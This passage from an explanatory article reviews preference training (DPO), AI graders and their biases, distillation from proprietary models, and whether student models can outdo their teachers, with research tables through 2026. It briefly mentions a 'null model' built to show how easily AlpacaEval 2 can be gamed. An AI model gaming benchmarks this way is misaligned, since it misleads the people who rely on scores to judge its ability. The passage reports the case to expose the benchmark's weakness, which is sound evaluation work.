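The votes support the new recipe more firmly for the larger models. Tülu 2+DPO 70B was trained on distilled data with DPO, while Llama-2-Chat-70B was trained with Meta's costly human feedback. They share a base model, and the ratings imply that people would choose Tülu 2 about 55% of the time. But Vicuna-33B also beat Llama-2-Chat-70B, despite an older, smaller base model and no preference training, so imitating ChatGPT may have been enough to beat Meta's model.

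LMSYS's ratings don't include Zephyr or Tülu 2 before DPO, so we can't use them to measure how much DPO added. The closest evidence comes from a later model, Google's Gemma 2 9B chat model, which rose from 36th to 25th in Chatbot Arena after Meng and colleagues trained it with SimPO, their variant of DPO. Voters can evidently notice the effects of preference training. But style also influences them, and few can check every fact in an answer.

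### Math, coding and academic tests

A confident tone or extra length doesn't raise the score on a test with definite answers. Ivison and colleagues ran the same set of these tests on Zephyr and the models it was said to rival.

| Test | Zephyr-7B | Llama-2-Chat-70B | GPT-3.5-Turbo (June 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 28.0 | 59.0 | 76.5 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 54.3 | 52.1 | 88.0 |
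| Big-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 44.9 | 49.0 | 70.8 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 58.6 | 60.9 | 65.7 |
| TydiQA (questions in many languages) | 23.7 | 44.4 | 51.2 |

Zephyr beat the large Llama in programming by only three or four problems out of 164, and was not far behind it in reasoning and knowledge. It scored about half as much as Llama in arithmetic and in languages other than English. GPT-3.5-Turbo was well ahead in everything except knowledge, where its lead was smaller, though Ivison and colleagues can't rule out that OpenAI had trained its models on some of the test questions.

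GPT-4's grades reflected part of this. Tunstall and colleagues broke down the MT-Bench scores by subject and found Zephyr competitive with the commercial models in several areas but much worse in math and coding. The average score hides this gap because higher scores in other areas can offset it.

Zephyr did very well for its size on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a set of multiple-choice tests. It scored 62.0 on ARC, which tests school science, and 84.5 on HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a text. Mistral-Instruct, built on the same base model, scored 54.5 and 75.6, and Llama-2-Chat-70B scored 67.3 and 87.3. Tunstall and colleagues attribute Zephyr's lead over other small models to DPO, but they give no leaderboard scores for Zephyr before DPO. DPO barely changed most of Tülu 2's scores on similar tests, so the SFT data is at least as likely to explain the lead.

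### Graders by 2026

Researchers have since found ways to reduce these biases, though none removes them. LMSYS (2024) added style terms to the formula that turns human votes into ratings, much as Dubois and colleagues had done with length. This lets it estimate a model's strength separately from its writing style. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* reports that AI graders show less harmful self-preference when they write out a long chain of reasoning before the verdict.

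Preference leakage has proved harder to fix. Li and colleagues collected human-labeled comparisons involving GPT-4 and its students, such as Vicuna and Alpaca, and compared GPT-4's judgments with the human labels. GPT-4's errors in favor of the related model were 17.8 points more frequent than its errors against it. Telling GPT-4 to be impartial didn't help (18.3), and step-by-step reasoning helped only a little (15.6). The best method estimated the bias on similar held-out comparisons and subtracted it, which left 7.3 points.

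AlpacaEval 2 has aged badly. According to Klu, its official leaderboard had not changed since December 2024 as of October 2026. The top entry, with a length-controlled win rate of 86.46%, is a "null model" built to show how easily the benchmark can be gamed. Researchers still use it to compare versions of DPO, as *SP^2DPO* (2026) does. Klu recommends Arena-Hard and human votes instead, but Arena-Hard also relies on an AI grader, and it showed more preference leakage than AlpacaEval 2 in most of Li and colleagues' experiments.

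## Does preference training work without GPT-4?

GPT-4 was the only judge in Zephyr's DPO stage and also wrote some of the answers. Other developers have used people, the student model itself, or small open models for both roles, and preference training still improved their students. Most of these experiments had some connection to a stronger model, usually through the data used to train the starting model.

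### Human preferences

DPO's first tests used no judgments from GPT-4 in training. Rafailov and colleagues (2023) trained a 6-billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts, using comparisons made by people. In GPT-4's evaluations, the model's summaries beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for a model trained with PPO. Human graders also preferred the DPO model's summaries to the PPO model's, by 58% to 42%. Supervised fine-tuning on the summaries people chose barely improved the starting model.

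"Direct Preference Optimization" also reports on a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained on Anthropic's collection of 170,000 conversations, each ending with two answers and a person's choice of the better one. Among the methods that needed little enough compute to be practical, only DPO produced answers that GPT-4 rated above the ones people had chosen. DPO's advantage over imitation therefore doesn't depend on GPT-4 choosing the preferred answers in the training data, and it was shown months before UltraFeedback existed.

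Meta later used DPO with human annotators on a much larger scale. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Dubey and colleagues (2024) describe six rounds of training for models of up to 405 billion parameters. In each round, annotators compared answers from different versions of the model, recorded how much better the winner was, and could edit it to improve it. Meta used a reward model trained on these comparisons to select the model's best answers for SFT, then applied DPO, mainly on the newest comparisons. Meta also tried PPO but found that DPO needed less computation and gave better results, especially in following instructions. Human evaluators rated the largest model about level with GPT-4. Much of the synthetic training data came from earlier versions of Llama 3, and OpenAI's models had no obvious part in the training. But Dubey and colleagues don't isolate how much DPO contributed to the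 result.

Human preferences have worked less well on open developers' budgets. In a 2024 comparison by Ivison and colleagues, public human-labeled datasets improved the model much less than UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labeled. On the AlpacaFarm data, GPT-4's preferences gave slightly better results than people's.

### Students that supply their own signal

Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) is especially relevant to Zephyr because it started from a version of Zephyr's SFT model. In *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) had the model answer 50,000 prompts from UltraChat. They paired each answer with the original from UltraChat and, without using a judge, always marked the original as chosen. They trained the model on these pairs with a loss of the same form as DPO's, then repeated the process with the improved model.

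The model's average on the Open LLM Leaderboard rose from 58.14 to 63.16, and its MT-Bench score rose from 5.94 to 6.78. On the leaderboard, it scored higher than the same model trained with DPO on UltraFeedback. More SFT on the same UltraChat answers didn't help, so the gain came from contrasting those answers with the model's own. The MT-Bench result is less striking because it is barely above the score Tunstall and colleagues measured for their own SFT model.

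SPIN did not use GPT-4, but GPT-3.5-Turbo had written every chosen answer. Chen and colleagues prove that training reaches its optimum only when the student's answers have the same distribution as the target data. SPIN therefore imitates a teacher more thoroughly, and its success is evidence for both the preference loss and distillation.

Self-rewarding models come closer to working without GPT-4. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the base version of Llama 2 70B on 3,200 conversations from Open Assistant, a collection that volunteers wrote and ranked. The training data also included 1,630 examples of how to score an answer, which the researchers had checked against the volunteers' rankings. The model then wrote four answers to each new prompt and scored them itself out of 5. The researchers used DPO to train it to prefer its highest-scoring answer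 to its lowest, and the new model repeated the process once.

| Stage | AlpacaEval 2, uncorrected | MT-Bench | Agreement with human rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 9.9 | 6.78 | 78.7% |
| After one round of DPO | 15.4 | 7.01 | 80.4% |
| After two rounds | 20.4 | 7.25 | 81.7% |

The model got better at judging answers as well as writing them. SFT on its highest-scoring answers, by contrast, brought no improvement. No OpenAI model wrote or judged the training answers, though GPT-4 graded both benchmarks. The model's answers grew from an average of 1,092 characters to 2,552 over the two rounds, which must account for part of the rise on AlpacaEval 2. The MT-Bench gain of 0.47 is modest but about as large as the gains DPO gave Zephyr and the biggest Tülu 2.

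### Learning from the difference between weak answers

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) went further and asked whether a student can learn from pairs in which both answers are worse than its own. They hypothesized that preference training can improve a model through the difference in quality between two answers (the delta), even when SFT on the better answer would make the model worse.

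A toy experiment shows an extreme case of this effect. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, used an average of 5.9 bold headings per answer when asked to include some. SFT on answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two raised it to 81.1, and in one sample the model set almost every word as a heading. The model had learned to use more headings, with no indication of where to stop. When both answers in each pair had three headings, DPO changed almost nothing.

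For their next test, Geng and colleagues used real answers from UltraFeedback. They removed those written by GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo and WizardLM-70B, which left only answers from models with lower Chatbot Arena ratings than the students they planned to train. In a separate experiment, they had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer 50,000 prompts and paired its answers with those of the 3-billion-parameter Llama. The table shows the results of both experiments for the 8-billion-parameter student.

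| Training of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Average of 8 tests | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.9 | 24.9 |
| SFT on the chosen answers from weaker models | 56.1 | 8.9 |
| DPO on pairs from weaker models | 64.5 | 26.3 |
| SFT on its own answers | 62.7 | 24.3 |
| DPO, its own answers over the 3B model's | 64.3 | 25.7 |
| DPO, the 3B model's answers over its own | 63.2 | 22.9 |

DPO's gains of 0.6 and 0.4 points are small enough that either could be partly luck, but the 8.4-point difference between DPO and SFT on the same weak answers is too large for that. Zephyr's ablation showed the same pattern less strongly, and this result supports the explanation that Zephyr's imitation run went badly because the answers were too poor to imitate. Reversing the preferences turned the small gain into a small loss, so the improvement depended on which answer in each pair was preferred.

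The experiment with filtered UltraFeedback still relied on GPT-4 as a judge, since GPT-4 had scored the answers in that dataset. The pairs of 8B and 3B answers involved no judge, because the 8B model's answer was always labeled as chosen.

### Matching Tülu 3 without GPT-4o

The main experiment tests the idea on the full training recipe of Tülu 3, the Allen Institute's successor to Tülu 2. Tülu 3 was trained on preference pairs for about 271,000 prompts. Models as large as 72 billion parameters wrote the answers, and GPT-4o scored them at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues, several of whom work at the Allen Institute, kept the prompts and the 8-billion-parameter SFT model but replaced all the pairs with new ones, in which one small model wrote every chosen answer and the next smaller model in the same family wrote every rejected answer.

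| Model | MMLU | GSM8K | MATH | AlpacaEval 2 | Average of 11 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 69.5 | 77.7 | 63.1 | 17.8 | 57.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 62.9 | 75.7 | 39.6 | 18.7 | 55.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 59.7 | 66.2 | 41.6 | 7.2 | 45.8 |
| Student before DPO | 66.1 | 76.0 | 31.2 | 12.2 | 57.2 |
| Student, Qwen 3B over 1.5B | 69.4 | 83.4 | 42.6 | 36.1 | 63.4 |
| Student, Llama 3B over 1B | 68.8 | 81.5 | 40.9 | 24.9 | 61.1 |
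| Student, Qwen 1.5B over 0.5B | 67.4 | 79.8 | 39.9 | 15.8 | 59.3 |
| Student, original Tülu 3 pairs | 69.8 | 84.2 | 42.6 | 32.8 | 63.0 |

The best of the cheap datasets matched the original. Its 0.4-point lead means little, because both teams picked their best run from several random seeds. GPT-4o rated the chosen answers in the original data higher, at 4.44 out of 5 against 3.98, but training on them gave no better results on average.

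However, Qwen 3B was not clearly weaker than the student. Their averages were about the same, and Qwen 3B did better on seven of the 11 tests and scored twice as high on MATH, so ordinary learning from a stronger teacher could explain some of the gains. Other results in the same experiment are harder to explain that way. On IFEval, Qwen 3B scored only 64.0, yet learning from its answers raised the student's score from 71.3 to 78.6. Qwen 1.5B scored about 10 points lower than the student on GSM8K, and the student still gained almost 4 points on that test.

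Geng and colleagues then used GPT-4o to judge their pairs of answers from Qwen 3B and 1.5B. It preferred the 3B model's answer 80.5% of the time. Training on GPT-4o's labels gave an average score of 62.9, no better than the 63.4 from always preferring the 3B model's answer. GPT-4o's labels raised the TruthfulQA score by nearly 5 points but lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score, probably because they also made the student's answers longer.

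Fixed labels had harmed Huang and Goyal's student model, which learned from pairs of Gemma and Mistral answers. The results probably differ because the two Qwen models belong to one family and write in similar styles, so quality accounts for more of the difference between their answers.

Across 21 datasets made from pairs of Qwen models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, results improved as the quality gap between chosen and rejected answers grew to about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then leveled off. Training the student to prefer the 72-billion-parameter model's answers to those of the 32- or 14-billion one made it worse than it was before. In these cases, the likelihood of both answers fell during training. Geng and colleagues suspect that DPO was making the student less likely to produce rejected answers that were far better than anything it could write.

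The gap between two models can also make a student worse. Qwen 3B was easier than Qwen 1.5B to talk into unsafe answers, and a student trained to prefer Qwen 3B's answers to Qwen 1.5B's became easier to persuade too. Its average score on three tests of resistance to such attempts fell from 90.1 to 74.7. Training on the original Tülu 3 pairs also lowered the average, to 79.1, so the prompts probably contributed to the drop.

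### Why two weak teachers can help a stronger student

Geng and colleagues prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, a simple classifier that draws a flat boundary through a space of $d$ features. A vector $\theta$ perpendicular to the boundary represents each classifier, and $\theta^*$ represents the correct one. When the data is evenly spread, accuracy depends only on the angle between $\theta$ and $\theta^*$. The cosine of this angle is $\alpha_0$ for the student, $\alpha_c$ for the better teacher and $\alpha_r$ for the worse one.

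Training the student to prefer the better teacher's labels moves it, on average, along $\theta_c - \theta_r$, taking all arrows to have length 1. This direction has a component of $\alpha_c - \alpha_r$ toward the truth, which is positive however bad both teachers are. The student begins to improve if

$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) > \alpha_0 \langle e_0,\, e_c - e_r \rangle$$

where each $e$ is the part of an arrow perpendicular to the truth, that is, the model's errors. The right-hand side is large only if the difference between the teachers' errors resembles the errors the student already makes. Random directions in a space with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so this term is usually close to zero. For a student with 80% accuracy and teachers with 70% and 60%, more than 2,000 features are enough for at least 90% of such pairs of teachers to help.

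The theorem explains the direction of the gains much better than their size. If the three models' errors are unrelated, the best stopping point in this example raises the student's accuracy from 80% to only about 80.2%. Their errors are probably related, though, because language models learn from overlapping web pages and often from each other. Training for too long moves the student toward the arrow $\theta_c - \theta_r$, whose accuracy is about 57%, lower than either teacher's. The model with 81 headings went wrong in much the same way.

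Gains of several points must therefore have other sources as well. The student may already have had abilities that SFT had not brought out, as Gudibande and colleagues argued about base models in general. A contrast between careful and careless answers may have been enough to bring them out. In some of the pairs Geng and colleagues inspected, the larger Qwen worked through a problem while the smaller one gave only an answer.

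### How much distillation remained

The best delta learning recipe used no answers or verdicts from OpenAI's models at the preference stage, but the student had already learned from human-written answers and GPT-4o's answers during SFT. Geng and colleagues note that this may have reduced the benefit of further SFT in their comparisons. It may also have made DPO more effective. They repeated the experiment on another SFT model, OLMo-2-7B, and again matched the results from the original preference data (55.0 against 54.8). They did not repeat it on a model that had never been trained on instruction data from stronger models.

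Meta made the small Llama 3.2 models, with 1 and 3 billion parameters, by shrinking a larger Llama and training the result partly on the predictions of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. It is less clear whether Qwen 2.5 also learned from other models. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), a Reuters story, describes an April 2025 paper in which researchers at Alibaba, Qwen's developer, used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material for smaller Qwen models. Qwen 2.5 had come out seven months earlier, so the paper doesn't show that OpenAI's models helped to train it.

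The comparison with Tülu 3 still holds. Both models had the same starting point, but only Tülu 3 was then trained on GPT-4o's judgments and on answers from models of up to 72 billion parameters. This extra supervision gave it no advantage on average. The experiment can't show that an open model could reach this level without distillation at any stage, including in the models it was built from. The self-rewarding Llama is closer to such a test, and its gains were smaller.

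### When the chosen answers matter more

Pan and colleagues trained the same Tülu 3 SFT model and concluded nearly the opposite, that the quality of the chosen answers matters most. Their strongest evidence comes from six datasets drawn from UltraFeedback, in which they separately varied the quality of the chosen answers and the gap in quality between chosen and rejected answers. Scores come from a reward model, and numbers closer to zero are better.

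| Mean score of chosen answers | Gap to rejected answers | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2.98 | 3.54 | 33.0 | 76.9 |
| −2.98 | 1.92 | 31.6 | 76.5 |
| −3.56 | 4.51 | 29.2 | 75.1 |
| −3.56 | 1.34 | 28.4 | 74.2 |
| −5.15 | 3.45 | 24.3 | 73.8 |
| −6.59 | 1.49 | 21.3 | 72.3 |

Widening the gap between chosen and rejected answers without changing the chosen ones added only 0.8 points on AlpacaEval 2 in one comparison and 1.4 in another, while improving the chosen answers and keeping the gap roughly the same added 7.1 and 8.7. DPO on the two worst datasets also lowered the student's IFEval score below its original 74.3.

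The same was true on a smaller scale for 4,603 prompts from Open Assistant 2. Pairing the best answers with the worst raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 12.7 to 20.9, while pairing poor answers with the worst raised it to 15.2 and lowered the IFEval score by almost 8 points. Good chosen answers also made the student's own answers more useful as training data. When Pan and colleagues replaced one answer in 10% of their UltraFeedback pairs with the student's best answer, the score rose by 4.9 points if the other chosen answers were good and by 1.9 if they were poor.

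The two teams' results mostly agree once the ranges they tested are compared. Geng and colleagues found that the quality of the chosen answers matters below the student's own level, as the weaker results with Qwen 1.5B show, but stops mattering once it reaches that level. UltraFeedback's answers came largely from 2023 models, and many must have been worse than what a student built on Llama 3.1 could write. Pan and colleagues were therefore probably working mostly in the range where both teams found that quality matters. Their gaps between chosen and rejected answers may also have been too wide for further widening to help, although the two scoring scales can't be compared directly.

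Some of the remaining difference comes from the choice of test. AlpacaEval 2 scores rise sharply when the chosen answers in the preference data are better, but Geng and colleagues mostly report an average of 11 tests that includes it. Even on chat, Qwen 3B was a better model than the student, so its success there doesn't contradict the claim that good examples matter.

Poor preference pairs still improved models a great deal in both sets of experiments. A student that learned from the answers of Qwen 1.5B, which scored 7.2 on AlpacaEval 2, went from 12.2 to 15.8. Pan and colleagues therefore overgeneralize when they write that nobody should expect a model to end up much better than its chosen answers.

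Together, the two papers suggest that a cruder signal of which answer was better might have worked nearly as well for Zephyr as GPT-4's verdicts, but that having good answers in the pool probably did raise its chat scores. Neither team trained Mistral 7B on UltraChat, so this is an extrapolation from a later and stronger student model.

### Later open models

The Allen Institute adopted delta learning in its next major release. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes reasoning models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. The developers first trained them with SFT on traces from two open reasoning models, DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B. More SFT, on traces from Qwen3 32B, made the model worse, so the developers paired those traces with ones from Qwen3 0.6B, a model about one-fiftieth the size, and trained on the pairs with DPO. About a sixth of the 200,000 prompts came from UltraFeedback.

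| Test | 7B before and after DPO | 32B before and after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 57.6 → 62.7 | 66.2 → 70.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 67.8 → 75.1 | 75.8 → 81.9 |
| PopQA (factual recall) | 20.8 → 24.7 | 33.1 → 37.0 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 74.9 → 74.8 | 85.3 → 85.2 |
| IFEval (instructions) | 77.9 → 75.9 | 83.9 → 80.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 43.9 → 50.6 | 69.1 → 78.6 |

These are large gains for models that had stopped benefiting from imitation, and most of them are on tests with definite answers. The method got more out of a strong teacher, since Qwen3 32B scored 70.9 on AIME 2025, above both students before DPO. It also needed no judge, which suited the developers because there were too few open reasoning models to fill a varied pool like UltraFeedback's. They had such a pool for the ordinary chat version of Olmo 3, and adding pairs that a language model had judged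 brought further gains. OpenAI's models were used only in minor ways in the reasoning recipe, such as GPT-4.1 generating test cases for checking programs.

Other developers have since reused the data. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some parts of its network. DPO on Olmo 3's pairs at first made this model less accurate than it had been after SFT, though the same recipe didn't do this to a conventional network. After the developers turned off the mechanisms that spread work evenly across the parts, DPO improved the quality of the model's answers without harming its reasoning.

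### The dispute over distillation in 2026

Some developers allegedly still rely on proprietary models, including as judges. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of drawing more than 16 million exchanges from Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. DeepSeek allegedly had Claude score answers against written criteria, as a reward model for reinforcement learning, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. DeepSeek's exchanges numbered just over 150,000 and served other purposes too, whereas GPT-4 rated about 256,000 answers for UltraFeedback. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* calls DeepSeek's use quite small and the impact of the three campaigns very mixed.

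In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI extended the accusation to six companies. Their report, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), calls distillation the core of the companies' development strategy. Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that China's commerce ministry rejected the charge as groundless and described distillation as a common and neutral technique. In the Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, a US official calls industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagree and also credit advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Neither side supports its view with a comparison of the same model trained with and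 without American output.

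## Can a distilled model outdo its teacher?

Distilled models sometimes outdo their teachers, though seldom by imitation alone, and much depends on what counts as outdoing them. If a student could never outdo its teacher, distillation alone could not have made an open model better than GPT-3.5 or GPT-4.

Most people would call a distilled model better than its teacher if it had a higher average score over a broad set of tests. It could also beat its teacher on one task and lose on most others, as a small model trained only for arithmetic might. Or it could get higher scores from a grader that shares the teacher's preferences, for instance by writing longer answers, without any gain in ability.

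### The case for a ceiling

Gudibande and colleagues list as one drawback of imitation that the resulting models are "roughly upper-bounded by the capabilities of the target proprietary model". They don't prove this, but their best narrow imitation model is consistent with it, scoring within four points of ChatGPT on Natural Questions without surpassing it.

A proof exists for an idealized case. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) consider $k$ experts who each answer an equal share of the training questions. Write $f_i(y \mid x)$ for the probability that expert $i$ gives answer $y$ to question $x$. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the SFT loss is lowest when the student's probabilities are the average of the experts':

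$$\hat f(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y \mid x)$$

The student's expected score is then the average of the experts' scores, so it can't exceed the best expert's score. With a single teacher, the student behaves identically to the teacher.

The proof assumes that the student samples from the probabilities it has learned, that every expert is equally likely to answer any given question, and that the student learns only from the experts' answers. None of these assumptions holds for real student models.

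### Averaging out errors

Suppose three experts answer yes-or-no questions, and each is right 70% of the time, independently of the others. All three are right on $0.7^3 = 34.3\%$ of questions, and exactly two are right on $3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 44.1\%$, so the majority is right on 78.4%. A student that has learned all their answers and samples one at random is right 70% of the time. If it instead always gives the answer it considers most likely, it gives the majority's answer and is right 78.4% of the time.

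Language models have a setting called temperature. At temperature 1, a model samples from its learned probabilities, and near 0 it almost always picks the most likely token. Zhang and colleagues prove that lowering the temperature amounts to a majority vote among the experts, and that under their assumptions no student can beat its best expert unless the temperature is lowered.

Zhang and colleagues tested this by training 50-million-parameter chess models to predict the next move in Lichess games, using only games between players below a certain rating. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't outperform the players it learned from. Zhang and colleagues suspect that a 1000-rated player plays roughly like a 1500-rated player who makes random blunders,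 which a vote removes, but that random blunders don't explain the gap between 1500-rated and 2000-rated players. The 1500 dataset also had the least variety in its moves. Lower temperature helped mostly in a small number of positions, where it presumably avoided a blunder.

The majority is more accurate than each expert only because their errors are independent. If the three experts had learned from one textbook and shared its mistakes, their majority would be right 70% of the time, like each of them alone. Similarly, a teacher that answers every question correctly with probability 0.7 can produce a student that is always right at low temperature, but a teacher that knows 70% of the answers and is consistently wrong about the rest can't. Even in the first case, the student outdoes only the teacher's random samples, since running the teacher itself at low temperature would give the same benefit.

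Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, reproduced the effect on factual questions. They built a network of facts about fictional people and places, created 100 simulated experts who each knew a random 20% of it and were wrong about the rest, and fine-tuned GPT-2 on paragraphs by these experts. The student answered more than 80% of questions correctly at temperature 0, but at temperature 1 it did only about as well as a single expert.

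They also describe two routes that don't need independent errors. If experts write mostly about what they know, the student can learn law from lawyers and cryptography from cryptographers, and so cover more subjects than either group. The student may also combine facts that are split between experts. If one expert knows who founded a company and another knows where that founder was born, a student trained on both may be able to say where the company's founder was born.

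The open chat models of 2023 were unlikely to benefit from a vote among their teachers. Zephyr's SFT data came from one model, GPT-3.5-Turbo. Its preference pairs drew on 17 models, but many of them had learned from ChatGPT, so they probably shared many of its errors. Learning from specialists was no more promising, because UltraFeedback assigned models to prompts at random. Zhang and colleagues add that removing errors doesn't show that a model can find solutions its experts could not.

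### Recognizing a better answer than one can write

A judge may be able to pick out a good answer that it would seldom write itself. If a student solves a problem in 30% of its attempts, at least one of four independent attempts will be right $1 - 0.7^4 = 76\%$ of the time. A judge that always spots a correct answer could train the student toward 76% accuracy, even if the judge's own answers were right only 50% of the time.

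Preference training works well with human judges, who find it easier to compare two essays than to write one. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Archit Sharma and colleagues doubt that it works as well with AI judges. They cite earlier evidence that language models are often better at writing answers than at telling good ones from bad. They suggest that this difference partly explains why preference training has such a good record with human feedback. Annotators paid to write thousands of answers may not write very good ones, but they still prefer good ones. GPT-4's answers don't suffer from a lack of effort, so they may already be about as good as the answers it would prefer.

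Even a perfect judge can only choose among the answers it is given. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this limit with a bandit model, a standard simplification in which a learner repeatedly picks from a fixed set of actions, each with a reward. Their model has 100 actions ranked by true reward, with the teacher's choices centered on the 80th percentile and the student's on the 40th.

They trained one copy of the student to imitate 500,000 of the teacher's actions. For a second copy, they sampled 500,000 pairs of actions from the student, labeled each pair using the true reward, and fitted a reward function to the labels. They then computed the ideal result of preference training from the formula that DPO is built on, with $\beta$ set to 0.1, as for Zephyr.

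Preference training improved the student, but imitating the teacher earned a higher average reward, even though the preference labels were flawless and the teacher was far from perfect. The student almost never tried a good action, so the pairs contained almost no good actions to reinforce. In theory, a smaller $\beta$ would move the student further from its starting point, but in practice it would rely on the fitted reward function where there was little data to fit it.

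The size of the effect depends on how much the student's answers vary. The numbers below illustrate this and are not Sharma and colleagues' results. Suppose the reward rises evenly from 0 to 1 over the 100 actions, the reward function is exact, and the student's choices follow a bell curve around the 40th percentile, cut off at either end.

| Standard deviation of the student's choices | Share above the 80th percentile | Average percentile after preference training |
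|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.003% | 50 |
| 15 | 0.4% | 62 |
| 20 | 2% | 74 |
| 25 | 5% | 81 |

Imitation averages 80 in every row. Preference training wins only in the last row, where about one in twenty of the student's own answers is better than the teacher's usual one. Sharma and colleagues likewise say that, for preference training to win, the student's samples must include actions above the 80th percentile and the labels must be reliable. The preference-trained student can then beat both imitation and the teacher, partly because its choices vary less.

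Zephyr's pairs didn't have this defect, since other models had written them, some of them much stronger than Zephyr.

### Students that knew more than their teachers

A strong student can also learn from a weak teacher. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this at OpenAI as a stand-in for a future problem, that of people supervising AI systems more capable than they are. They fine-tuned a small model on correct labels for a task, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model from the GPT-4 family on those labels, mistakes included. They also trained the large model on correct labels to see how well it could do. Their main measure is the share of the gap between the two that the student recovers:

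$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak teacher}}{\text{student with correct labels} - \text{weak teacher}}$$

A student that only copied its teacher would have a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0%. If the teacher were 60% accurate, the student 70%, and the same student trained on correct labels 80%, the PGR would be 50%.

Students beat their teachers in almost every setting, but by very different amounts. On 22 language classification tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On chess puzzles, students recovered over 40% when the teacher was only a little weaker and close to nothing when it was far weaker. They usually recovered about 10% when predicting which of two ChatGPT answers people would prefer, which is the task closest to the judging in Zephyr's recipe.

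Burns and colleagues suggest that the labels mainly show a large model which of its existing abilities to use, rather than teaching it the task. They think the teacher's mistakes follow no pattern that the model learns easily, so it partly ignores them. Larger students agreed with their teachers' errors less often than smaller ones. But with longer training, students began to fit the errors too. Stopping at the best point would have raised the recovered share by about 15 percentage points on the language tasks, but finding that point requires knowing the right answers. For the weakest teacher and the largest student, adding a loss term that rewards the student for keeping to its own confident predictions raised the share from about 25% to nearly 80%.

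For long written answers, plain imitation of a weak teacher does much worse. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026) used a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 chat model, improved with DPO, to train the 7-billion-parameter version. The scores are averages over AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard.

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Teacher, 3B, before DPO | 22.8 |
| Teacher, 3B, after DPO | 37.8 |
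| Student, 7B, before training | 35.2 |
| Student after SFT on the improved teacher's answers | 35.9 |
| Student after SFT on contrastive answers | 48.0 |
| The same student after a further DPO stage | 52.7 |

Training on the teacher's ordinary answers left the student just below the teacher, as the ceiling argument predicts. The researchers then generated contrastive answers by comparing the teacher before and after DPO and favoring tokens that DPO had made more likely. An AI grader scored the student trained on these answers 15 points above the teacher. Part of that lead is an artifact of the comparison, because the contrastive answers were better than the teacher's ordinary ones, and the 3B teacher itself rose to 45.5 when trained on them. The student's knowledge and arithmetic hardly changed, with MMLU going from 71.8 to 71.4 and GSM8K from 80.4 to 80.2.

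The same idea has since worked on problems with right answers. Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, took a 1.5-billion-parameter model that reinforcement learning had improved from 28.5% to 51.3% on AIME 2024, and used it to teach a 7-billion-parameter model that already scored 56.7%. Training the student to match the teacher dragged it down to about 50%. Training it on the difference between the teacher before and after reinforcement learning lifted it to 63.1%. The ideal result of this method is

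$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{student}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{after}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{before}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

where $\alpha$ controls how far the student may move. It has the same form as the formula for what DPO learns, with the improved and original teacher in place of the chosen and rejected answers. Feng and colleagues derive it from the identity behind DPO, that a model's change from its starting point encodes the reward that produced the change. Delta learning exploits a similar contrast between two weak models' answers. In all these cases, the student got past its teacher because it kept its own abilities and borrowed only a direction.

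### Distillation on the student's own answers

Zephyr learned entirely from text that other models had written. In on-policy distillation, which became common in 2025 and 2026, the student writes the answer. At each token, the teacher provides its probabilities for the next token, and training moves the student's probabilities toward them. The student therefore gets corrections in situations that its own mistakes lead to, which the teacher's answers would never contain.

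The method's target is still the teacher. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, show that it is equivalent to reinforcement learning with a particular reward, the log of the ratio between the teacher's probability for an answer and that of some reference model, and with the usual penalty for leaving that reference. The two terms have equal weight, so the student stops at the teacher. If the reward has a weight $\lambda$ above 1, the ideal student goes further:

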